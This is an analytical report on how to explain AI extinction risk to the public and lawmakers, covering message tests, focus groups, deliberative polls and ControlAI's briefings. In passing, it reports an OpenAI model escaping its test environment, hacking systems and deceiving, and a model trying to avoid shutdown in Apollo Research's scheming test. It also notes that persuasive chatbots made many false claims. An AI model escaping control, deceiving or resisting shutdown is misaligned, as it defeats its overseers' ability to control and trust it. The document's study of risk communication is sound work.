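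Soares's figures come from his search for endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public. Soares was also asking his readers to pre-order the book. The endorsements show that some senior people outside the field will support a blunt message, but they are weak evidence of how ordinary readers would respond. British parliamentarians signed ControlAI's statement, which names extinction, and this is better evidence that the word doesn't put off every politician.

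In *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, Gabriel Alfour, who originated ControlAI's strategy, recommends a firmer rule that policy organisations make sure their members mention extinction when they talk to politicians. He would leave practical compromises until all politicians have heard about the risk.

Part of this case is about honesty and holds whichever opening works better. Suppose Marian, the imaginary councillor, reads a booklet about AI and unemployment, then hears the director of the group that published it say on a podcast that unemployment is a minor worry next to extinction. Even if every sentence in the booklet was true, she would reasonably wonder what else the group had left out.

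However, honesty only requires the group to state its main fear somewhere prominent, not necessarily in the opening line. A booklet could begin with unemployment and explain on the same page that its authors worry more about extinction. The argument also doesn't apply to writers who don't share the fear. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, would mislead their readers if they began with extinction as though they expected it.

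### The case for starting with what people already worry about

Some people who would begin with everyday harms are just as worried about extinction. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains the risk to non-specialists, says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that it is his primary concern, but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, expects big protests to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. Neither view depends on assuming that the public can't follow the argument about catastrophe. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make online videos about AI safety, says he can explain it to his parents, and the article puts much of the blame on specialists who see talking to lay people as a chore.

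*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes this case in the most detail and names three psychological barriers to messages about extinction.

- People avoid thinking about death, so they may turn away from a message about everyone dying.
- People misjudge exponential growth. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person half an hour, up from a quarter of an hour seven months ago. Someone who expects it to gain another quarter of an hour every seven months would predict tasks of under three hours after five years. If the length doubles every seven months instead, the answer is about 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks.
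- People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. An office clerk can picture losing a job to a machine, but nobody has any experience of human extinction.

These barriers are plausible, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they took them from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. The first barrier also doesn't fit well with Johanna's experiment, in which the most frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk. People may avoid the thought later, when nobody is paying them to read.

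Web search data give some support to the claim that interest in extinction doesn't last. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its 22-word statement, and the AI Safety Summit that November had little effect on them. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that search data are volatile and a limited guide to what people care about.

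More people say they worry about everyday harms. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey, which Trippenbach and colleagues use throughout, 60% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports that 79% of Americans worry that the government has no plan for the displacement of entire industries, and argues that voters see AI and the rising cost of living as a single threat.

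### What the message test measured

Trippenbach and colleagues tested their view on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three for each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Each message appeared roughly 3,500 times.

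This method is called maximum difference scaling. Suppose a message appears 100 times, and people pick it as the most compelling 30 times and the least compelling 20 times. The simplest form of scoring gives it plus 10. A message picked equally often as most and least compelling scores zero.

| Theme | Overall result | Where it did comparatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | First | People aged 65 and over |
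| Children | Second, with the most consistent scores | People aged 65 and over, and women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | Lower half | Ages 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Lower half | Ages 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Last | Ages 18 to 24, who put it fourth of six |

The rankings at the top and bottom are probably reliable, at least for these 18 messages, because the sample was fairly large, came from five panel providers, and was weighted by age, gender, region, education and 2024 vote. But the abstract overstates the result by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". It came fourth among the youngest adults and second from last in some other groups.

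The results also don't support the stronger conclusion that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". Participants chose the best message from sets of four, so one theme had to come last even if all 18 messages would persuade people to act. The researchers asked which messages were compelling but didn't ask anyone to act on them. To find out whether a message about extinction works at all, they would have needed a group that saw no message and a measure of action, such as signatures on a real petition.

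Three messages are also little evidence for judging a theme. One of the mental health messages was written as if by someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. It scored so badly that without it the theme's average would have risen to zero. Poor wording could have lowered the score for existential risk too, and three different sentences might have moved it up a place or two.

Weapons of mass destruction did better than inequality and mental health, which complicates the recommendation to begin with everyday harms. How easily people can picture a danger may matter more than how close it is to daily life. If so, a specific account of a catastrophe, such as an attacker using AI to make a pathogen, might do better than the word "extinction".

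Mental health did poorly, although Trippenbach and colleagues name it among the harms that campaigns should begin with. Jobs ranked first, but even they may be a less useful topic than that suggests. Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely saw a threat to their own job as a political issue and often thought it was up to them to retrain. People who think this way might find a message about jobs highly compelling and respond by retraining rather than by taking political action.

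The ranking also changes with the question asked. Clearer Thinking, which makes free tools for better reasoning, asked people how worried they were about 16 possible problems with AI. They were most worried, by a wide margin, about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. The October test had no separate theme for any of these, so which everyday harm does best in a test depends partly on which harms the researchers included.

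The organisations behind the test had a view before they ran it. The Centre for Future Generations wrote *From catastrophic to concrete* with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, a campaign agency. Seismic's earlier announcement, *On the Razor's Edge*, had described public concern about AI as "about to break into the mainstream". But they think everyday concerns are the best way to get rules strong enough to deal with existential risks as well, so they have no interest in making extinction look unimportant.

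### Whether concern about jobs or children leads to rules on catastrophe

Trippenbach and colleagues' plan depends on what they call spillover. Suppose parents are angry about teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and legislators respond by making companies test their systems before release, pay for independent audits and protect whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against a system that might escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting agenda.

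They also say that beginning with everyday harms could fail if legislators settle for an age limit on chatbots, which could satisfy parents without addressing an AI system that copies itself to other computers. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy whom Transformer interviewed, fears that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns will drop existential risk altogether. McCoy replies that Congress will pass AI legislation anyway, and that organised groups will decide what it contains.

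Whether an introduction helps address both extinction and everyday harms probably depends on the law that campaigners request. A duty to test systems before release can cover both if testers look for both, whereas a ban on romantic chatbots for children covers only everyday harms. An introduction that begins with harms to children is therefore more likely to serve both aims if it ends by asking for testing.

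Some everyday harms may also divide readers by party, while extinction is not obviously tied to any party. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues argue in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026) that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. Clearer Thinking found no significant link between political alignment and overall concern about AI, but conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination.

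### An order that seemed to work in focus groups

A writer doesn't have to choose a single theme. Engagious ran focus groups on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026 to see how people reacted to a longer argument that moved from one theme to another. The groups were made up of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down while they listen to a script, so researchers can see which sentences they like or dislike. A discussion afterwards can show why.

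The script that Engagious recommends has four parts:

1. Present problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. The Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment that was meant to contain it, hacked other systems and engaged in deception.
3. Future dangers, from people using AI to cause a catastrophe or seize control, to AI becoming a threat by itself.
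4. Six policies, including government testing, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

The second part was new in August. In July the script had cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, to make catastrophe believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the incident, which most participants had not heard of. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that future dangers no longer seemed like implausible scaremongering.

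This fits the AI Impacts polls, in which the argument from expert opinion did worst of the eleven. An incident gives people a reason to take the danger seriously without having to trust a chief executive. Hearing how a model got out of its test environment also teaches them more about AI than hearing that Altman is worried.

The comparison between July and August is weak, though, because Engagious changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better, and began acknowledging that the subject sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. Engagious also does not report the number of participants or their dial scores.

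Engagious had also decided before the research to begin with present problems. It doesn't report trying the reverse order, with extinction first and jobs last. So the tests suggest that people will listen to a warning about catastrophe after hearing about present problems and a real incident, but they don't show whether people would listen if the warning came first.

Focus groups can show how people understand a message and what bothers them about it. In August several participants mentioned *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so writers should be aware that some readers may imagine a machine that hates people. One liberal woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?", which is close to Marian's objection to the licensing office. A survey with fixed answers could easily have missed both reactions.

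Focus groups can't show how many people in the country would react the same way. The groups are small, one confident speaker can influence the rest, and people who have just discussed AI for an hour are unlike people who glance at a leaflet. They also can't show whether anyone is still worried a month later. The description of the script as "compelling" also needs some caution because the opposing script, which praised AI, contained what Engagious itself calls "a wide variety of weak arguments". A well-written case for faster development would have been a harder test.

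The results of the dial tests and the message test can be reconciled because the tests prepared people differently. Trippenbach and colleagues showed people isolated statements, and existential risk came last. Engagious spent several minutes preparing people, who then took catastrophe more seriously. A slogan about extinction may therefore fail even if a 16-minute article about it succeeds. Campaigners who would rather leave extinction out can also cite a finding from July that participants supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

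### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Some critics object to discussing extinction anywhere in an introduction because they say it distracts people from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, fraud and deepfake pornography. *Big bang, low bar*, which defends taking existential risk seriously, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, but accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

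One version of this claim is that individuals who read about extinction become less worried about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested it in their three experiments with news headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so they would all sound alike.

Headlines about existential risk slightly raised people's ratings of that risk. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms, compared with seeing no headlines. A negative number would support the critics. The last column comes from the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants and repeated questions from the first two.

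| What people rated about present harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant |
| Whether AI can cause them (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.14, not significant |
| How likely they are within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| How large their impact would be (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

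(Significance is after Hoes and Gilardi's correction for the number of tests.)

The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which just missed statistical significance. Half of that experiment's 3,000 participants were British. In the third experiment, the same measure rose slightly. Calculating back from that experiment's published p-values shows that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point scales is unlikely. So if a few headlines about extinction do reduce people's worry about present harms, the immediate effect is probably tiny.

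People in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Given this study's results, campaigners can stop worrying that a paragraph on extinction will make readers indifferent to bias, though their critics can point out that readers still take bias more seriously.

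But people can rate both dangers as high because rating one high doesn't require rating the other lower. Newspapers, funders and parliaments have to divide limited space, money and time. If a parliamentary committee has ten hearings on AI and spends four on superintelligence, six are left for present harms, even if its members are as worried about those harms as before.

Whether the warnings have taken attention away from present harms depends on what would have happened without them. If the committee would have held ten hearings anyway, all on present harms, the warnings displaced four of them. If it would have held only five, all on present harms, the warnings led to one more hearing on those harms. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured individuals' opinions, so they can't distinguish these cases. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating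 AI systems as if they were human, agrees that the study leaves open questions about agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

The warnings' effect on funding is especially hard to trace. Critics who think the warnings work as advertising say the warnings attract investment, some of it at the expense of people in poorer countries. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the warnings, and that even if the warnings did attract investment, critics would still have to show that the extra money drew attention away from present harms. This challenge is fair but leaves the question open. Someone could count hearings, grants and news stories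 before and after the 22-word statement of May 2023, but ChatGPT had come out only six months earlier, so it would be difficult to separate the two effects.

The search data contain one small hint that attention to extinction and to everyday harms can rise together. In August 2025, after news coverage of the death of a 16-year-old, searches for "AI extinction" rose and searches for "AI suicide" rose much more. Trippenbach and colleagues think the rise in "AI extinction" searches was a by-product of the rise in "AI suicide" searches. If so, a present harm led some people to look up extinction. But one month of searches is very little evidence, and it concerns public curiosity rather than legislators' time.

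### What mobilises people and what informs them

The message test measured what people said would move them to act, but not what they had learned. A message can easily do well on the first and badly on the second. Jobs ranked first, so a campaigner guided by the scores might write that AI is about to take the reader's job. But Bengio and colleagues call the early evidence on employment mixed. A more accurate message would say that some kinds of work look more exposed than others and that economists disagree about what comes next, though it would probably score worse.

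Mentioning extinction doesn't necessarily make a message informative either, as the 22-word statement showed. Describing the Hugging Face incident explains the danger better, provided the writer also says what OpenAI had asked its agents to do and how far hacking a company still is from ending humanity. A writer who wants to alarm people has a reason to leave out both details.

Writers of an introduction meant to inform could first decide what readers need to know, then use message tests to choose the opening and the examples. The introduction might begin with jobs, explain how developers train AI, describe the Hugging Face incident, and then say that its writers fear extinction but many researchers think it very unlikely. A slogan about children would probably collect more signatures, but the signers would know less about what they were supporting.

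## Whether people understand and remember what they were told

Most tests of AI risk messages measure whether people become more concerned. Neither greater concern nor a signature on a petition shows whether someone understood what they were told. The closest evidence on learning comes from short lessons about AI and from long public discussions. It suggests that people learn definitions fairly easily but make less progress in understanding how AI systems learn, which is the starting point of the argument that people could lose control of AI.

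### Feeling informed and being informed

People are often wrong about whether they understand something, so asking them is the simplest test but an unreliable one. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overrate how well they understand a mechanism until they have to explain it. Their participants rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, wrote down how the devices worked, and then rated themselves again. On average, the second ratings were lower.

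The same thing could easily happen to readers of a short introduction to AI risk, though that research wasn't about AI. Suppose Marian's neighbour reads her booklet, finds it clear, and rates his understanding at eight out of ten. Marian then asks him why engineers can't just look inside an AI system to see what it is aiming at. He has no idea, and lowers his score to five. His knowledge hasn't changed, but a researcher who had recorded only the first score would have called the booklet a success. A very readable text might even strengthen the illusion, because readers can mistake ease of reading for understanding. This could also explain some of the extra confidence people reported after the Harvard lecture.

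Studies of AI lessons often rely on self-ratings. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) reports a pilot with 14 people, whose average self-rating for understanding AI rose from 33.9 to 51.6. Their average self-rating for dealing with persuasion by AI barely changed (25.4 before and 25.9 after), so they weren't giving higher answers to everything. However, they might feel better informed and still fail a test of what they learned.

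*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) was a larger study with a control group. After playing the part of a language model in training, 141 people rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for the 133 people in the control group. The gap is about 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large. But the ratings don't show whether the exercise taught people more or only made them feel more capable.

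### What short lessons teach

Researchers who tested people's knowledge have found that short lessons teach something. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) compared an interactive tutorial with static text, testing people before and after on four topics, including fairness and language models. People who used the tutorial improved on three of the four. People who read the static text also learned something, and which format worked better depended on the topic. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who writes articles or booklets, since plain text is much cheaper to produce than an interactive tutorial.

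However, people may learn the examples in a lesson without being able to use the idea elsewhere. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), trainees on a robotics programme took lessons on AI with a quiz after each unit. Their quiz scores rose clearly, but their scores on two general tests of AI literacy did not improve significantly. The first group had only 13 trainees, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. The general tests may also have covered things the lessons didn't.

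The same could happen with an introduction to AI risk. Someone who has read *A case for AI safety* may remember its boat-racing example and answer questions about it correctly, but fail to recognise the same problem in a program that schedules hospital appointments. A good test therefore needs at least one example that wasn't in the text.

Some evidence also suggests that beginners gain most. In *We need to avail ourselves of GenAI to enhance knowledge distribution* (2025), a small group of older adults used a tool for learning about AI, and their average literacy score rose by 0.55 points. The person with the lowest starting score, 1.64, gained 2.18 points, while one who started at 3.91 lost 0.36. This resembles the Harvard lecture, where newcomers' estimates moved most. But some of this pattern would appear without any lesson, because a person who scores unusually low, perhaps through tiredness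 or bad luck, will probably score higher the next time, and an unusually high scorer will probably score lower.

### What people learn from a long discussion

A deliberative poll gives people much more time and help than a booklet does. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford University in the 1980s. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, organisers first survey a random, representative sample of citizens on a set of policies. They then give the participants balanced briefing materials, bring them together in small groups, and let them question experts who disagree with each other. Participants then answer the survey again. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, they don't have to agree on recommendations.

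The most useful figures come from a forum on AI glasses and similar devices that Meta organised with Fishkin's laboratory in November 2025. The 319 American participants answered five multiple-choice questions about AI before and after the forum (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

| Question | Correct before | Correct after | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| What "frontier AI" means (roughly, the most advanced models) | 51.2% | 78.7% | +27.5 |
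| What a "hallucination" is (a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact) | 38.4% | 55.0% | +16.6 |
| What AI wearables are | 46.1% | 60.3% | +14.1 |
| How AI models learn | 40.0% | 47.2% | +7.2 |
| What kind of data language models use | 12.0% | 13.4% | +1.4 |

People learned the vocabulary much better than they learned how AI works. After reading the briefing, discussing it and questioning experts, more than half still couldn't say how AI models learn.

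The result may understate what people can learn. The forum was about glasses, and its briefing materials covered definitions, uses and limitations, so participants may have spent very little time on how training works. The question about data also looks unusual. If it had four options and one right answer, people guessing at random would have done about twice as well as the participants. Participants may have had to tick several boxes, or most of them may have shared the same mistaken belief.

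The gains in vocabulary may also be slightly overstated, because participants had already seen the questions and could have looked up the answers. A control group answered both surveys without attending, but the laboratory reports the knowledge results only for people who attended.

### Whether learning makes people more worried

People in these forums generally became more positive about AI. The share of Meta's 2025 participants who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose from 38.2% to 47.2%. An earlier Meta forum took place over one weekend in October 2023, with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that positive views of AI rose in all four countries, by 4 to 9 points.

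Among the 2023 participants in Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data also rose, by more than 11 points. So people can learn about a danger and become more favourable to the technology in the same weekend.

Meta sells AI products, which is a reason for caution, though an advisory committee checked the briefing materials and the experts on the panels disagreed with each other. Self-selection may matter more, because people who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be more inclined than others to like them. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people for the 2023 forum. About a third were interested in taking part, and fewer than one in ten eventually did.

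*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* describes another deliberative poll with similar results, this one unrelated to Meta's products. Participants discussed whether governments should use AI in relocating refugees, helping people on welfare into work and deciding on parole. The study, which had a control group, found that participants learned about the three uses and became more supportive of them overall. This fits the weak general tendency for people who know more about science to like it more.

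But none of these events was about loss of control. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on a Colorado law about automated decisions. The lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 poll on AI agents, in which six companies collaborated, with 503 participants in the United States and India. Participants preferred agents for low-risk tasks but were open to riskier uses, such as medical and financial ones, if there were safeguards. People have a reason to feel better about AI when they learn that a chatbot can be useful at work, and a reason to feel worse when they learn that nobody can reliably check what an AI system is aiming at. A balanced weekend event on extinction risk could therefore move opinion in either direction.

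### Knowing about a law and supporting it

Knowledge may also have little to do with policy support. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, when the European Union was still preparing its AI Act. They built a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers help to predict which others, and used it to calculate what share of the variation in one answer each other answer explains. These shares can overlap, so they don't add up to 100%.

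| Other answer in the survey | Share of variation in having heard of the EU rules | Share of variation in supporting legal requirements for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in information about AI | 70.0% | 0.5% |
| Voting intention | 26.6% | 13.4% |
| Having searched for information about AI | 15.8% | 0.0% |
| Having recently seen or heard about AI in the media | 4.7% | 12.3% |
| Fear that AI will become uncontrollable | 1.1% | 0.4% |
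| View of whether the EU rules are strict enough | 0.1% | 32.9% |

About 40% of the people who were very interested in AI had heard of the EU rules, compared with 7% of those who weren't interested at all. But having heard of the rules accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in support for legal requirements. Support depended much more on what people thought of the rules. Of those who thought the rules weren't strict enough, 93% wanted legal requirements for AI, compared with 73% of those who thought the rules were too strict.

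That last link is partly true by definition, because someone who finds the rules too weak wants rules. Support was also 90% overall, which left little variation to explain and is probably why fear played a surprisingly small role. People who feared that AI would become uncontrollable were more likely to call the EU rules too weak, and others were more likely to call them appropriate, but more than 92% of each group wanted legal requirements.

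Exposure to information was related to support, which was 92% among people who had recently come across AI in the media and 82% among those who had not. Cremaschi and colleagues also mention trust as a basis for support, but their network doesn't include a measure of it. The survey took place only once, so it can't establish cause and effect. Still, the pattern fits Marian's refusal to sign the petition for licensing.

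### What an extra hour buys, and how long it lasts

Long formats teach people more in total, but they can look very inefficient per hour. Meta's 2025 participants went from an average of 1.9 correct answers out of five to 2.5, a gain of about two-thirds of a question. The laboratory doesn't say how long the event lasted. If people spent six hours on it, they gained about 0.11 correct answers per hour. A 16-minute article would match that rate if only 3 readers in 100 got one more question right. An article with that result would not be a success, so gain per hour is a poor way to choose between formats. It is more useful to compare how many people end up understanding the argument and what it costs to get them there.

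A better comparison of short and long formats exists for opinions, though it comes from research on political persuasion rather than AI risk. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Most talked for an average of nine minutes with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to change their mind on a political issue. Others read a 200-word message by the same kind of model, which takes about a minute.

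Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions by 2.9 percentage points (41%) more than its written message did, which implies that the message moved them by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. A message that takes a minute to read therefore had most of the effect of a nine-minute conversation. If the same is true for AI risk, a short text might produce much of the immediate change in concern. It might not produce much of the understanding, though, because people can accept a conclusion faster than they can learn the reasons for it.

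Changes in opinion also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. If the 6.4-point rise at the Harvard lecture faded at that rate, about 2.5 points would have remained by mid-April. This is only a rough guide, because an hour with a live speaker is quite different from nine minutes with a chatbot, and news about AI could shift people's estimates in the meantime.

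Knowledge and concern may also fade at different speeds. Suppose a reader of a short introduction remembers a month later that AI is dangerous but has forgotten why. Measured by a survey of concern, the introduction would be a lasting success, even though the reader would have no understanding left, as the term is usually defined.

### Chatbots as explainers

Many people who want to know why some scientists fear AI will ask a chatbot instead of looking for an article. They can ask it questions as they go, as they could in a personal briefing, and millions of people who will never get such a briefing can use a chatbot.

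But a chatbot that persuades people well can still inform them badly. Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to people's moral values. The most persuasive strategy was to give plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the models were given only a basic instruction to be persuasive.

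Many of the extra facts were wrong. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and 62% of them were accurate. With other strategies it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. People therefore heard nine or ten false claims per conversation when the model was told to use information, compared with about two at most otherwise. Another AI model checked the claims, but its ratings agreed fairly closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

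The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. The number of claims mattered instead, and models that made more claims got more of them wrong. A model can therefore be more persuasive and less accurate even when nobody intends to deceive.

Most people who ask a chatbot for an explanation don't tell it to persuade them. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. The models also date from May 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but newer models were not always more accurate in these experiments. The share of claims that were inaccurate was about 13 percentage points higher for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-3.5, which was more than two years older.

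There is also evidence in favour of chatbots. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had people discuss 65 policy proposals with six leading models, then compared the changes of opinion with those in four earlier deliberative polls. Opinions tended to move in the same direction in both, which the researchers take as a sign that the models' influence is broadly desirable. The result is reassuring, but it concerns what people concluded, not what they learned. People can move towards a policy without understanding the arguments for it, simply by agreeing with the chatbot.

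A group that writes introductions could reduce the danger by offering a chatbot that answers only from a set text. At Meta's 2025 forum, participants could question a chatbot limited to the briefing materials, and 56.5% of them did. A chatbot on AI risk could use a text that people on several sides of the dispute had checked. Someone would still have to test its answers, since it could misstate even a good text. The group should also tell users which company made the underlying model, because that company may have an interest in how dangerous AI sounds.

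### Five questions that test understanding

The illustrative questions below cover why the risk might arise, what experts dispute and what people could do about it. The last two columns show how people might answer if they had picked up only alarm or only reassurance.

| Question | Answer that shows understanding | Only alarmed | Only reassured |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a test, an AI system tried to avoid being switched off, although nobody had told it to. How could this happen? | Developers trained it instead of writing its behaviour, so it may have learned that staying on helps it finish its task | It has woken up and wants to live | A programmer put that in and can take it out |
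| A hospital trains a system to shorten its waiting list. The list shrinks because the system makes appointments harder to request. What went wrong? | The target didn't match what the hospital wanted | The system turned against the patients | Nothing, because the list is shorter |
| Two systems are equally capable. One answers questions about parcels, and the other can spend money and rent computers. Which needs closer supervision, and why? | The second, because it has more opportunities to do harm | Both equally, because any AI could end the world | Neither, because they are only software |
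| Why do some well-informed people think AI is very unlikely to cause extinction, and what might a worried expert reply? | For example, institutions adopt technology slowly and have time to adapt, but a system that acts on its own might not leave them that time | Those people work for AI companies | It is science fiction, and there is no serious reply |
| A law makes companies test AI systems before release. What could the tests catch, and what could they miss? | They could catch dangerous behaviour in situations the testers thought of, and miss it in others | They would catch nothing, and only a ban would help | They would catch everything that matters |

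People should answer in their own words, because recognising a right answer in a list is easier than producing one, and because writing an explanation exposes the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's belief that they understand something better than they do. Two markers could give one point per question without knowing who had read the introduction. The hospital example is left out of the main introductions so that readers can't earn the point by remembering the boat race.

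The test shouldn't reward people for being worried. Before using it, a researcher could give it to well-informed people, several who fear extinction and several who think the fear is exaggerated. Both groups should get close to full marks. If one group keeps losing points on the same question, that question is probably measuring agreement, and the researcher should rewrite it. The researcher would ask about concern in a separate question, because Marian could have scored five out of five in March without being worried.

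The researcher would also need a comparison group and a second test a month later, with new examples. Suppose people who read an unrelated article average 1.5 on both tests, while people who read the introduction average 3.5 on the first and 2.5 on the second. The introduction would have raised scores by two points at first, and half of that gain would have remained after a month.

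## Whether briefings work on lawmakers

Nobody seems to have tested whether members of a parliament understand AI risk better after a briefing. Campaigners count signatures, speeches and bills instead, and by those measures the best-documented campaign, ControlAI's, has done well. ControlAI had no contacts in the British parliament when it started in autumn 2024. By May 2026 it had signatures from 125 parliamentarians, and by September an MP had introduced a bill that ControlAI drafted. The campaign has not produced a law, and nobody knows how many signatories could explain the argument they endorsed.

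### What happens in a meeting

Most meetings began with a cold email. García Martínez (who also writes as leticiagarcia) first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, and writing to people at random worked better than she expected. Many replied only after several reminders, and some thanked her for persisting. Between September 2024 and February 2026, she gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to their staff alone.

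Her advice suggests a rough order for the 45 minutes, though not a fixed script. The briefer starts with the 22-word statement on extinction risk and hands over the list of signatories. Opening with "AI poses an extinction risk" would invite the question "how so?", which a campaigner has little authority to answer. Parliamentarians look through the list for names they know, and some remark that even Bill Gates is on it. The briefer admits that they were also surprised that people who build AI had signed, then explains what worries those people. If a parliamentarian suspects the chief executives of talking up their products, the briefer points to people with no product to sell, such as Hinton.

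Next, the briefer uses the phrase "grown, not built" to explain how developers train AI. To support this, leticiagarcia cites a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that people understand maybe 3% of how these systems work. The briefer then says that companies are building agents as well as tools. Agents are systems that carry out tasks with little human instruction. It helps here to quote Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who said in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

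For evidence, ControlAI uses Apollo Research's 2024 experiment on scheming, which comes with a two-minute video and an article in *The Times*. According to the article's headline, ChatGPT tried to stop itself from being shut down. The headline is easy to remember but leaves out what the researchers had told the model to do. A lawmaker who hears only the headline will probably assume that the model needed no prompting.

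The briefer can add the comparison with bridges and medicines, and cite a YouGov poll that ControlAI helped to run. In that poll, 79% of people in Britain supported an AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove that systems are safe before releasing them. Parliamentarians also respond well to press cuttings and often ask to keep them.

The briefing ends with a request to sign ControlAI's statement. The statement warns about extinction and superintelligence but doesn't mention a ban. It also praises specialised AI, for example in medicine, and says that Britain can have the benefits if it keeps its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

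Early on, people warned García Martínez that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction", and she sometimes believed them. She kept the word because it mattered to her and only a few people had objected. This was reasonable, since a few objections are weak evidence that nobody would sign.

Opening with famous names may work better on lawmakers than on other people. Expert opinion did badly in the AI Impacts polls, but an MP has to defend a signature in public and can do so by pointing to Nobel laureates. However, an MP could sign because of the names and take in little of the rest. A reader of leticiagarcia's post asked how she showed that AI was a greater extinction risk than asteroids or weapons of mass destruction. She didn't reply, and none of the arguments she describes gives a probability, although a lawmaker deciding how much time to spend on AI would want one.

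### What the signatures count

By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers leticiagarcia met had signed. She trusts signatures more than praise, because parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. A year later, 125 had signed, according to lgonza and a co-author. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. The share of people who signed after a meeting had risen to about 48.5%.

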